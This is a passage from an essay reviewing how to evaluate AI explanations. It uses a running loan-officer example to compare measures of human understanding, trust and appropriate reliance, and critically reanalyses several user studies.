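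Schemmer and colleagues argue that people weren't simply following the AI more often, because their relative self-reliance didn't fall significantly. The experiment was too small to support this firmly. Relative self-reliance fell by 2.4 points, but the test result is compatible with a fall of up to about 10 points, as large as the rise in relative AI reliance. The explanations may have improved people's judgment or made the AI generally more persuasive, as in the used-car experiment.

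Reporting relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance separately can reveal a trade-off. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples produced higher relative AI reliance than feature importance alone, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. Both estimates were imprecise, with plausible values ranging from almost no difference to 33% for the rise and 25% for the fall. An average of the two rates might have shown little change and hidden both effects.

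High rates on both measures are desirable, but Schemmer and colleagues don't expect anyone to reach 100%, because some errors follow no pattern a person could detect. They propose counting reliance as appropriate when the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. None of the three loan officers meets this standard, because none makes more than 80 correct decisions.

That standard is too strict when the model is more accurate than the person using it and its errors are entirely random, because the person can then do no better than match the model by following every recommendation. Schemmer and colleagues designed their measures for tasks where many of the errors have a pattern.

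All of these measures also require that each case has a known right answer and that people either accept or reject the advice. Raees and Papangelis point out that text from a generative AI often has no fixed right answer. An officer who receives a page of reasoning from a language model might also accept half of it and rewrite the rest, which none of these rates can describe.

### Following too often, or in the wrong cases

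P's results can support opposite conclusions about whether P should follow the model more or less. P made 74 correct decisions with the model's help, compared with 72 alone and 80 for the model alone, which suggests P should follow it more. But P also followed 18 wrong recommendations and rejected only 8 right ones, which suggests P should follow it less. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance leads to this contradiction because it combines the mistake of following the AI too often or too rarely with the mistake of following it in the wrong cases.

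To separate them, Guo and colleagues define a person's *reliance level* as the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation when it differs from the person's own. They then compare the person with an imaginary decision-maker who sees the same information and uses it perfectly, but can choose only between the person's judgment and the AI's. Four results matter:

- **B** is the person's actual result.
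- **R₀** is the better of two simple policies, always following the AI or always following the person's own judgment.
- **R** is the best result that the perfect decision-maker could expect.
- **Rₘ** is the best result that the perfect decision-maker could expect while following the AI exactly as often as the person did.

The loss from following at the wrong rate, and the loss from following in the wrong cases, are then:

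reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀)

At the bank, the officers and the model disagreed about 40 applications. Suppose 20 of these came from salaried applicants, and the model was right about 18 of them. The other 20 came from self-employed applicants, and the model was right about 6. If nothing else on the form helps predict who is right, the best policy is to follow the model on the salaried applicants and the officer's own judgment on the self-employed ones. That gives 18 + 14 = 32 correct decisions on the 40 disputed applications. Adding the 56 applications that the officers and the model both got right makes R equal to 88. R₀ is 80, the result of always following the model.

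| | P | Q | R (the officer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the model when they disagreed | 30 of 40 | 10 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Best expected result at that rate (Rₘ) | 84 | 80 | 88 |
| Actual result (B) | 74 | 78 | 68 |
| Correct decisions lost by following at the wrong rate | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Correct decisions lost by following in the wrong cases | 10 | 2 | 20 |

Officer R follows the model in half of the disagreements, the same share as the perfect decision-maker, so all 20 lost decisions come from following it in the wrong cases. Q chooses well which cases to follow the model in, but follows it far too rarely. Dividing the lost decisions by R − R₀, which is 8 here, gives Q a reliance loss of 1 and a discrimination loss of 0.25, while officer R has 0 and 2.5.

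Q and R therefore need different help. Telling Q how accurate the model is might be enough to make Q follow it more often. R would gain nothing from following the model more or less often, so R needs an explanation that shows where the model tends to fail. P follows the model somewhat too often, but loses more by choosing the wrong cases in which to follow it.

Measuring poor reliance by the number of correct decisions lost also gives small mistakes less weight. If an officer and the model were equally likely to be right about some group of applicants, the officer's expected accuracy would be the same whether they followed the model or their own judgment. A count of overreliance would still include every case in which the officer followed the model and it was wrong.

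Guo and colleagues applied their method to a 2021 experiment by Bansal and others in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to improve performance because they caused overreliance. Guo and colleagues found that people followed the AI more often than they should have, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions. An explanation that only made these people more sceptical would probably not have helped much.

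In Lai and Tan's earlier experiment on fake hotel reviews, people made better decisions when they were told the AI's accuracy than when words in the review were highlighted. Guo and colleagues found that the two groups had similar reliance loss, but the group told the accuracy had less discrimination loss. This is a little surprising, because the accuracy figure is the same for every review and can't show which verdicts are wrong. It may still have helped people decide when their doubts were strong enough to justify overriding the AI.

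With this method, it is hard to work out what the perfect decision-maker could have known, because few real applications are exactly alike. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues in effect let the perfect decision-maker learn the right answer to each case from the experiment's own data. At the bank, that would raise R from 88 to 96, and the officers would be blamed for missing errors that nobody could have spotted. The researchers also ran a more cautious analysis that grouped similar cases, and it supported the same conclusions.

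### When behaviour changes but stated trust doesn't

People who say they rely on an AI tend to follow its advice more, but the relationship is not strong. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' self-reported reliance had a correlation of 0.425 with how often they followed the AI's advice, explaining only about 18% of the variation in their behaviour. Participants who reported relying on the AI more were also somewhat more likely to use its explanations, while those who used the underlying evidence reported relying on the AI less.

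Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, changed people's behaviour without detectably changing what they said about their trust. They studied the probabilities that a model displays with its predictions. A model is *calibrated*, in the sense that machine-learning researchers use for probabilities, if events that it gives an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. But people may not treat a stated 80% as 80%. According to prospect theory, a psychological account of decisions under risk, they tend to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. A standard formula for the weight that a person gives to a stated probability p is:

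w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Nizri and colleagues set γ to 0.71, an international survey's estimate for people in the United States. With that value, a stated 90% feels like about 79%, and a stated 10% feels like about 17%. They therefore adjusted the displayed numbers in the opposite direction, so they would display a model's estimate of 79% as roughly 90%.

They tried this in two experiments, each with 20 cases per person. In one, 150 people saw a forecast of the chance of rain and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people played loan officers. They rated how likely they were to approve a loan, saw the model's estimate of the chance of repayment, and could then change their rating. After each case, participants learned what had happened and rated their trust in the model from 1 to 7.

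Calibrating the model had little effect on people's decisions, but adding the prospect-theory adjustment to the calibrated model brought their decisions significantly closer to its predictions in both experiments. Their trust ratings didn't differ significantly between the original, calibrated and adjusted versions. The ratings did respond to some differences, since people gave the lowest ratings to a version whose predictions were unrelated to the outcomes. Each version had only 30 or 35 people, so the experiments could have missed a modest difference in trust.

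Nizri and colleagues suggest that behaviour may reveal people's trust better than their own ratings do. Another explanation is that the adjustment changed how likely rain or repayment seemed, and people acted on that probability without trusting the model any more than before. A loan officer who sees a 90% chance of repayment instead of 79% has a stronger reason to approve the loan, even if the officer's opinion of the model is the same.

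The closer match between decisions and predictions also doesn't show that people relied on the model more appropriately, since a loan officer whose decisions matched every prediction would repeat all of the model's errors. Nizri and colleagues compared the versions by trust and by this match, but not by how many good loans people approved or how often they caught the model's mistakes.

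## Whether one goal can stand in for the other

Measuring both understanding and trust takes time, so an evaluator might measure only one and infer the other. This might work if, as Hoffman and colleagues propose "by hypothesis", good and satisfying explanations help users develop a good mental model, which then lets them trust the AI appropriately and perform well with it. But in the same paper they warn against assuming that people who perform well have good mental models, and suggest comparing the mental models of the best and worst performers.

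The hypothesis combines four premises:

1. A good explanation makes the user's mental model more accurate.
2. The improved mental model covers where the system fails, as well as what it outputs.
3. The user applies this knowledge to the case at hand.
4. The user's trust and reliance follow from that judgment.

The argument depends on all four premises, so it is less certain than any one of them. If each premise had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all four hold would be about 41%.

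### From explanation to mental model

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that a full account of a large neural network would be faithful but too complicated for a loan officer, while one simple enough to follow would omit or misstate what the network does. They cite Adebayo and colleagues, who tested methods that highlight the parts of an image that matter to a model. Some of these methods produced similar pictures even after the researchers randomised the model's learned parameters, so the pictures can't have conveyed much about what the model had learned.

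Afroogh and colleagues also turn the dilemma into a formal paradox. If a simple model matches the opaque one completely, the opaque model could have been understood all along and needs no separate explanation. If it doesn't, someone needs a third model to explain how the two are related, then a fourth, and so on. The same reasoning would imply that a road map needs a second map to explain it, because it leaves out most of the landscape. But drivers can test a map by following it, and users can test an incomplete explanation by using it to predict the system's outputs. Language models' explanations of their own answers passed this test in a study by Mayne and colleagues, although the predictors were also language models.

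Hoffman and colleagues acknowledge a different risk, that explanations can suppress curiosity and reinforce a flawed mental model. This can happen when an explanation overwhelms people with detail or the system gives them no way to ask questions. Learners also use "knowledge shields", arguments that let them hold on to an oversimplified view. The first premise is therefore true of only some explanations and users, and evaluators have to test it each time.

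### From outputs to errors

Suppose two banks use identical copies of a loan model, and an officer at each bank can predict every recommendation, so both would get a perfect score on a forward simulation test. At the first bank, most of the self-employed applicants the model refuses would have defaulted. The second bank is in a town full of seasonal businesses, and most of these applicants would have repaid. The model makes many more mistakes at the second bank, but the officers can't learn this by studying the model, because the difference is in the borrowers.

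An explanation can realistically help the officer learn which kinds of application the model often gets wrong, but not recognize every error. When there are only two possible answers, an officer who could always tell whether the model's output was wrong would always know the right answer and wouldn't need the model.

*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022) argues that an explanation can improve people's understanding of the model's decision boundary because it comes from the model. But the explanation can't improve their understanding of the right answers or of the model's errors unless they have their own intuitions about the task.

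People often do have such intuitions, and the paper concludes that combining them with explanations can reveal errors. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of an AI that diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and highlights a spot outside the lung. A doctor who knows where the lungs are has good reason to doubt the diagnosis. The loan officer who knows about an applicant's hospital stay is in a similar position.

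The second premise therefore depends on what users already know. In an experiment where laypeople do an unfamiliar task, explanations may not help them catch errors, even though the same explanations would help a professional.

### From general knowledge to the case at hand

A loan officer may know that the model struggles with self-employed applicants and still accept its recommendation for one at the end of a long day. Miller (2023) argues in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* that people often don't engage with explanations enough to make better decisions. In a study Miller describes, many expert board-game players paid little attention to an AI assistant's recommendations, and adding explanations didn't help because the players typically ignored those too.

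Design can change how much attention people pay. In experiments that Miller cites, people overrelied on recommendations slightly less when they had to think before accepting them, for instance by making their own decision first. Their performance didn't improve significantly, though, and they liked these designs least.

Miller would go further and often drop the recommendation. The user would propose an option, and the tool would present evidence for and against it. At the bank, an officer inclined to approve an application would see that missed payments count against approval and a high income counts in its favour.

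Miller compares this tool to a friend called Prudence, who comments on your plans, and ordinary explainable AI to a friend called Bluster, who announces an answer and defends it. When Miller surveyed more than 100 people at a talk, only three preferred Bluster. But the experiments on making people think first suggest that people's preferences are weak evidence of what helps them. Miller recommends the approach only for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, so it may not suit an officer with a long queue of applications.

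### Knowing one's own ability

To decide whether to follow the model, an officer must compare its likely accuracy with their own. Suppose the model is right about 32 of the bank's 50 self-employed applicants, and an experienced officer working alone would be right about 40. The experienced officer should rely on their own judgment for this group, but a new officer who would be right about only 25 should follow the model despite its errors. A new officer who knows exactly how often the model fails, but feels as capable as the experienced one, will decide alone and be right about seven fewer applicants than the model.

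In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) studied how people's views of their own ability affect their reliance on AI. They gave 249 people multiple-choice logic questions based on short passages. Participants chose an answer, saw an AI's advice, and could then change their answer. They answered two sets of six questions, and after each set they estimated how many they had got right. The AI was right on four questions in each set. Half the participants saw explanations that highlighted the phrases most important to the AI's answer.

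The table divides participants by how they judged their performance on the first set.

| | Underestimated themselves | Judged themselves accurately | Overestimated themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| Final answers that agreed with the AI | 70% | 69% | 59% |
| Relative AI reliance | 65% | 58% | 27% |
| Relative self-reliance | 67% | 41% | 27% |

People who overestimated themselves followed the AI less often and did much worse than the 67% they would have scored by always following it. The explanations had no detectable effect on reliance or accuracy.

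He and colleagues formed the groups in a way that exaggerates these differences. They counted people as overestimating themselves if their estimate was higher than their score, so people with low scores were more likely to be in that group, and someone who got all six questions right couldn't be in it. This may also be why people who underestimated themselves did better than those who judged themselves accurately. The difference in agreement with the AI is somewhat better evidence, but it has the same problem to a lesser degree, because following an AI that is usually right raises a person's score.

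Between the two sets, half the participants took a four-question tutorial that showed them the right answers and explained their mistakes. Among those who had misjudged themselves, the average error in their estimates fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. Accuracy rose from 46% to 51% among people who had overestimated themselves, which wasn't a significant change, but fell from 73% to 55% among those who had underestimated themselves. He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial may have made the second group feel superior to the AI.

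A simpler explanation is that people selected for unusually high or low scores tend to score closer to the average next time, whatever happens in between. These before-and-after comparisons included only people who took the tutorial, so they can't separate its effect from this tendency. When He and colleagues compared everyone's performance on the second set, the tutorial made no significant difference. The study gives evaluators a reason to measure how people judge themselves, but it is weak evidence about how a tutorial affects their reliance.

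### From judgment to trust

Explanations can also affect trust without changing the user's mental model. Afroogh and colleagues reject the assumption that explanations can calibrate trust. They cite research in which people took the presence of explanations as a sign that the AI was competent, instead of judging each explanation by its content. An officer who reacts this way may trust the model more after reading an explanation that should have raised doubts.

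This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to calibrate trust by adding explanations. But it doesn't refute the idea that a better mental model leads to more appropriate trust, because the explanations may not have improved people's mental models. To refute it, researchers would have to measure both understanding and trust, and find people whose understanding improved but whose trust didn't become more appropriate.

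Reliance may not follow even from appropriate trust, because workload and other circumstances also affect what people do.

### Four loan officers

Understanding might be neither sufficient nor necessary for appropriate trust, even if it often leads to it. Testing this requires a fair standard for when trust is appropriate. Fok and Weld imagine two loan applicants with identical details, both of whom an AI judges unlikely to default. One repays and the other defaults. Under the usual definition, which they call *outcome-graded* reliance, following the AI was appropriate for the first applicant and inappropriate for the second, although nobody could have told them apart. They prefer *strategy-graded* reliance, which is appropriate when the user follows the AI wherever it can be expected to do better than the user.

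Suppose all four officers below have the experienced officer's skill, so they judge self-employed applicants better than the model does and salaried ones worse. By the strategy-graded standard, they should follow the model on the 50 salaried applicants, where it is right 48 times, and their own judgment on the 50 self-employed ones, where they are right 40 times, for a total of 88 good decisions. In the table, an accurate mental model means accurate beliefs about how the model works and what it will recommend.

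| | Appropriate trust | Inappropriate trust |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate mental model | Amir knows how the model weighs income and missed payments. He also knows that it misjudges irregular incomes, so he decides on self-employed applicants himself. | Beth can predict 98 of the model's 100 recommendations. They make sense to her, so she follows them all. |
| Inaccurate mental model | Carl thinks a programmer wrote the model's rules, and he often mispredicts its output. But he has read an audit of its accuracy for each group, and he trusts it only with salaried applicants. | Dina believes that the model checks every application with the applicant's employer, which it doesn't. She follows every recommendation. |

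Amir and Carl each make 88 good decisions, while Beth and Dina each make 80. Amir and Beth would get similar scores on a prediction test, which would not show that their trust differs. Amir and Carl differ in understanding, but their decision records would look the same.

Beth's case shows that being able to predict a system isn't sufficient for appropriate trust. A defender of the hypothesis could fairly object that her mental model is inaccurate because she is wrong about the system's competence. Hoffman and colleagues include "What mistakes can it make?" among the questions that explanations should answer. But then evaluators can't use a prediction test alone to establish that someone has an accurate mental model. Even accurate beliefs about the system's competence aren't sufficient for appropriate trust, because a user can still be wrong about their own ability, as the new officer was.

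Carl's case shows that understanding how a system works isn't necessary for appropriate trust. He would have trusted the model less if the audit had found more errors, so his trust isn't a matter of luck. Afroogh and colleagues make a similar point about acetaminophen (paracetamol), which people have used safely for decades although scientists don't fully understand how it works. Clinical trials, rather than knowledge of the mechanism, justify its use.

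Here too, Carl's accurate beliefs about the model's competence could be counted as part of a mental model. In that sense, some understanding is probably necessary for appropriate trust across different kinds of case. But Carl got his from a table of results, without needing an explanation of the model.

A track record has limits. If the audit covered 50 self-employed applicants and the model was right about 32, its estimate of 64% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish this group from salaried applicants, for whom the model was right 96% of the time. But if only three of the 50 were florists, the audit would provide almost no evidence about the model's accuracy for florists. A track record can also go out of date, for instance in a recession. Because Amir knows that the model relies on past income, he can expect it to become less accurate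 before any new defaults appear in the record, while Carl has to wait for them.

Fok and Weld note that an officer who defers to an AI only because of its overall record can't do better than the AI. To do better, the officer needs to know when the AI tends to fail. Their example is a camera's automatic exposure, which usually works but can go wrong in a snowy landscape. Experienced photographers recognise the situation and override the automatic setting.

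### Checking the answer

Sometimes people can rely on an AI appropriately without understanding it or knowing its track record. Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions to the extent that they let users verify the AI's answer. Suppose an AI highlights a path from a maze's entrance to its exit. Finding a path might take a long time, but checking this one is quick. The user needs to understand mazes but doesn't need to know anything about the AI. A large family of problems, the NP-complete problems, seem to be hard to solve but have solutions that are easy to check.

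Fok and Weld are mainly interested in *complementary performance*, which means that a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. When answers are easy to check, even a poor AI can make this possible. In one of their examples, a person who labels images with 80% accuracy gets help from an AI that is right only 10% of the time. If the person can recognise every correct answer from the AI and solves the remaining cases alone, the expected result is:

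team accuracy = AI accuracy + (1 − AI accuracy) × person's accuracy = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82

Most explanations don't make answers this easy to check. An AI might wrongly judge a film review to be positive and highlight a plausible reason, such as a sentence praising the special effects, when the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. An AI can also give a bad reason for a right answer, which may lead the user to reject the answer. Even a user who avoids this mistake has to solve the problem from scratch. Highlighting works much better when the question is where Albert Einstein was born and the AI highlights a sentence from a trusted source that names Ulm as his birthplace.

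Fok and Weld support their argument with a table of 29 tasks from earlier studies. In five of them, explanations let people verify the AI's recommendations, and in all five people and AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, where explanations didn't allow verification, people and AI together did better than either alone in only three, and in those three they also did so when people saw just the AI's recommendations and confidence scores.

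The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already had the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. The five successes also came from one maze task and four question-answering tasks, so something else about those tasks might explain why people and AI worked well together.

A loan officer can verify little about a loan decision. Checking whether the applicant missed two payments would catch an error in the data but not a bad prediction based on correct data.

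Fok and Weld conclude that for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether it helps the user check the answer. A valid path through the maze is useful even if the AI reached its answer another way. In such tasks, appropriate reliance is not evidence that users have an accurate mental model of the AI. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help people learn about an AI's capabilities over time, and they limit their argument to individual decisions.

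### What evaluation is for

If the purpose of an explanation is to improve decisions, researchers could measure the decisions instead of understanding or trust. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) takes this approach and defines three measures of an explanation's value.

Suppose 60 of the bank's 100 applicants would repay, so approving everyone would produce 60 good decisions. A perfect reasoner who used all the information about each application would make 88. The officer makes 82 with the model's recommendations alone and 80 after the bank adds explanations.

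| Measure | What it shows | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic value | The most that anyone could gain by using the information about each case | 88 − 60 = 28 |
| Human-complementary value | The part of that gain that people's decisions don't already capture | 88 − 82 = 6 |
| Behavioural value | How much the explanation changes people's results | 80 − 82 = −2 |

The theoretic value depends only on the decision task and would be the same for any explanation. Guo and colleagues prove that a perfect reasoner gains nothing from an explanation calculated from the details of a case and the model's output, because the explanation adds no information to them. Explanations can help people only because people don't fully use the information they have.

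For this reason, they reject the claim that explanations must allow verification. An explanation that doesn't reveal the right answer may still help people use what they know, for instance by indicating that the model is unreliable and that they should rely on their own information.

Guo and colleagues also reanalysed Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that most influenced the AI raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. But highlighting random words raised it by 7, and the margins of error overlapped. Much of the benefit may therefore have had nothing to do with what the highlights conveyed about the AI. Perhaps they made people read more carefully or follow the AI more often. An evaluator who measured only decisions and had no group with random highlights could easily have attributed the gain to better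 understanding.

Understanding a model matters more directly when nobody is deciding whether to follow a recommendation. An engineer fixing a model needs to know why it makes mistakes, and an auditor needs to know whether it penalises women. An applicant contesting a refusal needs a true account of the reasons for it. Fok and Weld exclude uses such as debugging and auditing from their argument and suggest that explanations may be better suited to them. Afroogh and colleagues, who are much more critical of explainable AI, also accept that its tools help developers debug models.

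Guo and colleagues show that an audit can also be treated as a decision. They trained one model on data that included toxic comments and another on data without them. A language model simulating an auditor then had to judge whether the model under review had been trained on toxic comments, using explanations that listed one to five features that were important inside that model. The simulated auditor's accuracy did not improve with one feature and rose by 4 percentage points with five. The calculations suggested that three features contained nearly all the useful information, so the simulated auditor failed to use most of it.

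This works when the auditor has a specific question and the researchers know the answer. But real auditors may find faults that nobody thought to ask about. Some questions also have no complete answer key. For example, a bank can't find out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. In those cases, evaluators need to test the auditor's understanding directly. For a loan officer who makes the same kind of decision every day, and whose results the bank can eventually check, decision quality is a better measure of success.

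Afroogh and colleagues want to change the goal. They argue that experts should test and certify AI systems, and that ordinary users should rely on the certification instead of on explanations, much as patients rely on medical expertise. They call this verification, by which they mean checking a system's performance, whereas Fok and Weld use the word for checking an individual answer. Certification could give many people the warranted trust that Carl has, but the certificate would need to report accuracy for different kinds of applicant, as Carl's audit did, not just overall accuracy.

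### Choosing measures for each use

In spring 2025, twenty researchers met at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, to develop better ways of evaluating explanations. One of them, Timo Speith, had reviewed 160 publications and found nearly 250 properties proposed for evaluating explainable AI. *Explainability in Focus*, the seminar's report by Stumpf, Teso and Daly, recommends choosing measures according to how people will use the system, because designers can rarely satisfy every criterion at once. It advises measuring both how well people think they understand the system and how well they actually do, and keeping trust separate from reliance.

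| Use | Measures to prioritise | Less important measures |
|---|---|---|
| Improving a model | Performance, and the quality of the explanations | Users' satisfaction |
| Auditing | Actual understanding, fidelity, stability across similar cases, coverage of many cases, and stated trust | Reliance, and the joint performance of people and AI |
| Supporting decisions | Performance and appropriate reliance | Actual understanding, which is optional |

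These priorities mostly make sense, but stated trust is an odd goal for an audit. Stumpf and colleagues write that auditors "should believe that they trust the system", yet a good explanation of a biased system should make an auditor trust it less.

In one proposed study of decision support, nurses would choose which patient should get an available intensive-care bed, first alone and then with an AI's ranking. The AI would be right 80% of the time, and the researchers would report the nurses' performance separately for correct and incorrect rankings. The design includes an optional test in which the nurses predict how the AI would rank new patients. Without that test, the researchers could tell whether explanations helped the nurses rely on the AI appropriately, but not whether they did so by improving the nurses' understanding of it.

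## Experiments that measured understanding and trust in the same people

The experiments that come closest to measuring understanding and trust in the same people mostly date from 2018 to 2022, so they tested explanations of classifiers and simple statistical models rather than language models' explanations of their own answers. Since then, the way people read, skim or take reassurance from explanations has probably changed much less than AI has.

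### More understanding, the same trust

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, asked 199 people to work out how an algorithm judges applications to a master's programme. The algorithm was a linear model that weighed fifteen attributes of each applicant and gave one of four decisions, from "strong reject" to "strong accept". To train it, two of the researchers graded 100 invented applicants by hand.

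Each participant used one of five web pages. The control page listed only the attributes. The other four pages showed applicants along with the algorithm's decisions, and differed in two ways. *White-box* pages had a bar chart showing how an applicant's attributes added up to the decision, and *black-box* pages didn't. *Interactive* pages let people change an applicant's details and watch the decision change, while *static* pages had a fixed set of applicants to scroll through.

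Participants then took a 12-question quiz and earned a bonus for correct answers. Five questions asked for predictions, such as which of three applicants had the best chance. Four asked which change to an application would help it most, for example a higher verbal score or a higher maths score.

Cheng and colleagues designed the other three questions to stop people from relying on common sense, such as the guess that better grades help an applicant. They hid the names of three attributes and asked, for instance, what would happen if "Unnamed Attribute 1" rose from 40 to 70, which people could not predict without studying the algorithm.

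Participants also rated their understanding and their trust on seven-point scales. The averages below are the control group's average plus each page's estimated effect.

| Page | Correct answers, out of 12 | Self-rated understanding | Trust | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| Black-box, static | 5.2 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 5.9 |
| White-box, static | 6.0 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 7.5 |
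| Black-box, interactive | 6.9 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 10.0 |
| White-box, interactive | 7.5 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 11.9 |

The paper's text reports that all four explanation pages significantly improved quiz scores, but its results table doesn't support this for the black-box static page. That page added about half a correct answer, with a margin of error of nearly one.

Cheng and colleagues also report that interactive pages added about two correct answers compared with static ones. The control group seems to have been counted as static in that comparison, because the published estimates are consistent with each other only if it was. Comparing the interactive pages directly with the static pages gives a gain of about 1.8 answers for the black-box pages and 1.5 for the white-box ones, which is still large on a quiz where the control group got fewer than five answers right.

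Some of the gain may have come from looking up answers during the quiz rather than from learning. The paper describes the time in the last column as spent using the pages "to answer quiz questions", so people with an interactive page may have been able to enter an applicant from the quiz and read off the decision.

Trust hardly changed. People who got nearly three more answers right reported almost exactly the same trust as people who had seen only a list of attributes. Each comparison with the control group has a margin of error of about half a point, so the study could have missed a small increase or decrease.

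This result counts against the idea that understanding an algorithm makes people trust it more. It is much weaker evidence on whether understanding makes trust more *appropriate*, because Cheng and colleagues measured only how much people trusted the algorithm. Nobody used it to make a decision, and the only standard for a good decision was the opinion of two researchers. Average trust could also have stayed the same because some people liked what they learned about the algorithm and others didn't.

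Comments from participants suggest that some withheld trust for reasons that a bar chart of the algorithm's weights does not address. Several objected to a machine making this kind of decision at all. One wanted to make their case to an admissions officer in person, and another thought an algorithm would miss exceptional cases.

The unnamed attributes caused distrust too. One participant complained that "the mystery variables have a lot of weight". Cheng and colleagues argue that this couldn't have affected their main results because every group saw the unnamed attributes. But the control page didn't show how much these attributes mattered, and the white-box pages did. The white-box pages may have given people an extra reason for distrust, which could have cancelled out some increase in trust.

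### Ratings of explainability and trust

Participants with more technical knowledge trusted the admissions algorithm more and felt that they understood it better, but they didn't score detectably higher on the quiz. Perhaps people trust an algorithm more when they feel they understand it, whether or not they actually do.

A larger comparison of explanations found partly similar results. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, gave 286 people 14 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, along with advice from a virtual agent that was right on nine of them. Participants saw either no explanation or one of seven kinds, including counterfactuals, similar past cases, a small decision tree and a table with a probability for each answer. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand, and when the agent was wrong, its explanation supported the wrong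 answer.

Silva and colleagues recorded how often people answered correctly, how long they took and how often they accepted right and wrong advice. Afterwards, participants filled in Jian and colleagues' trust questionnaire and a 30-item survey about how explainable the agent seemed. The survey included statements such as "I understood the agent's reasoning", but the study didn't test whether participants actually understood it.

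People who found the agent more explainable also trusted it more, with a correlation of 0.56. The correlation between finding it explainable and answering correctly was 0.15, so perceived explainability accounted for about 2% of the variation in performance. Perceived explainability also had no detectable relationship with how often people took the agent's advice, whether that advice was right or wrong.

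Silva and colleagues conclude that their results confirm an intuition that explainable agents are inherently more trustworthy. The correlation between questionnaire ratings is weak support for this, because someone who gives generous ratings on one questionnaire will probably do the same on another in the same sitting, whatever the agent did.

The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence, and it gives a different answer. The explanations changed how well people felt they understood the agent but didn't detectably change their trust in it. Counterfactuals scored 177 on the explainability survey, compared with 158 for no explanation and 145 for the table of probabilities. Average trust in the eight groups ranged only from 60.5 to 66.2, with no significant differences. The groups also didn't differ significantly in how many questions they got right or how often they followed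 the agent.

With about 36 people per group, the study could have missed modest effects. Unusually, the researchers told participants that a different agent was advising them on each question, whereas the loan officer works with the same model every day. Participants therefore had no reason to learn how any one agent behaved, which may have kept trust flat.

### Predicting a model without catching its mistakes

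Studies that record decisions can show whether people who know what a model will do are better at using it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018; final version published 2021) reports four experiments on this question with 3,800 people. Participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a model that added up amounts for features such as bathrooms and floor space.

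In the first experiment, the model used either two or eight features, and its formula was either shown to participants or hidden. The researchers built the two-feature and eight-feature models to make the same predictions for all but one of the test apartments, so any difference in participants' behaviour came almost entirely from how the model was presented.

For each of 12 apartments, participants went through three steps:

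1. They guessed what the model would predict.
2. They saw its prediction and rated their confidence that it was right.
3. They gave their own estimate of the price.

The distance from the model's prediction to a participant's guess shows how well the participant knew the model's behaviour, and the distance to their final estimate shows how closely they followed the prediction.

People who saw the two-feature formula guessed the model's predictions most accurately, but on ten ordinary apartments they followed the model no more closely than people who saw eight features and no formula. They should have followed it more, because the model's prices were more accurate than their own. They reported a quarter of a point more confidence in the model on a five-point scale, but the difference was smaller and not statistically significant when the researchers repeated the experiment.

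The last two apartments were odd. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and didn't account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so its price was far too high. People who could see the formula stayed closer to this price than people who couldn't.

This seems strange at first because the formula makes the flaw easy to find, and the researchers themselves had used it to choose apartments that the model would misprice. But they were looking for faults, while participants were trying to price an apartment and had a set of numbers to take in.

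Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the visible formula overloaded people with information, so they overlooked the odd layout. They also suggest that participants' guesses about the model influenced their own estimates. People who knew the model well would guess that it would give a high price, then see that guess on the screen while estimating the real value. People without the formula wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed a lower price. If this explanation is right, a false belief about the model helped them make a better estimate.

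The later experiments help separate these explanations.

| Experiment | Participants | Main change | Effect of a visible formula on correcting the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | None | Worse |
| 2 | 750 | Lower prices, typical of the United States | Worse |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they saw the model | No detectable effect |
| 4 | 800 | People didn't guess the model's predictions, and half saw a warning about odd layouts | Worse without the warning, no detectable effect with it |

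The fourth experiment removed the guesses, and the formula still did harm, so the guesses can't fully explain the effect. A warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms eliminated the difference, which fits the idea that people had failed to notice the layout.

These results don't show that understanding a model makes people worse at using it. In the first two experiments, people who saw the eight-feature formula were the worst at guessing the model's predictions, so people can see a formula without understanding it. But the fourth experiment used only the two-feature model, whose formula had helped people guess most accurately in the earlier experiments, and people still did not easily catch its mistakes.

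The evidence on mistakes comes from only a few unusual apartments, all with too many bathrooms, and from one kind of model. The finding about ordinary apartments is firmer, since three experiments showed no sign that people followed a model more when it was simple and visible.

### The same explanations in two tasks

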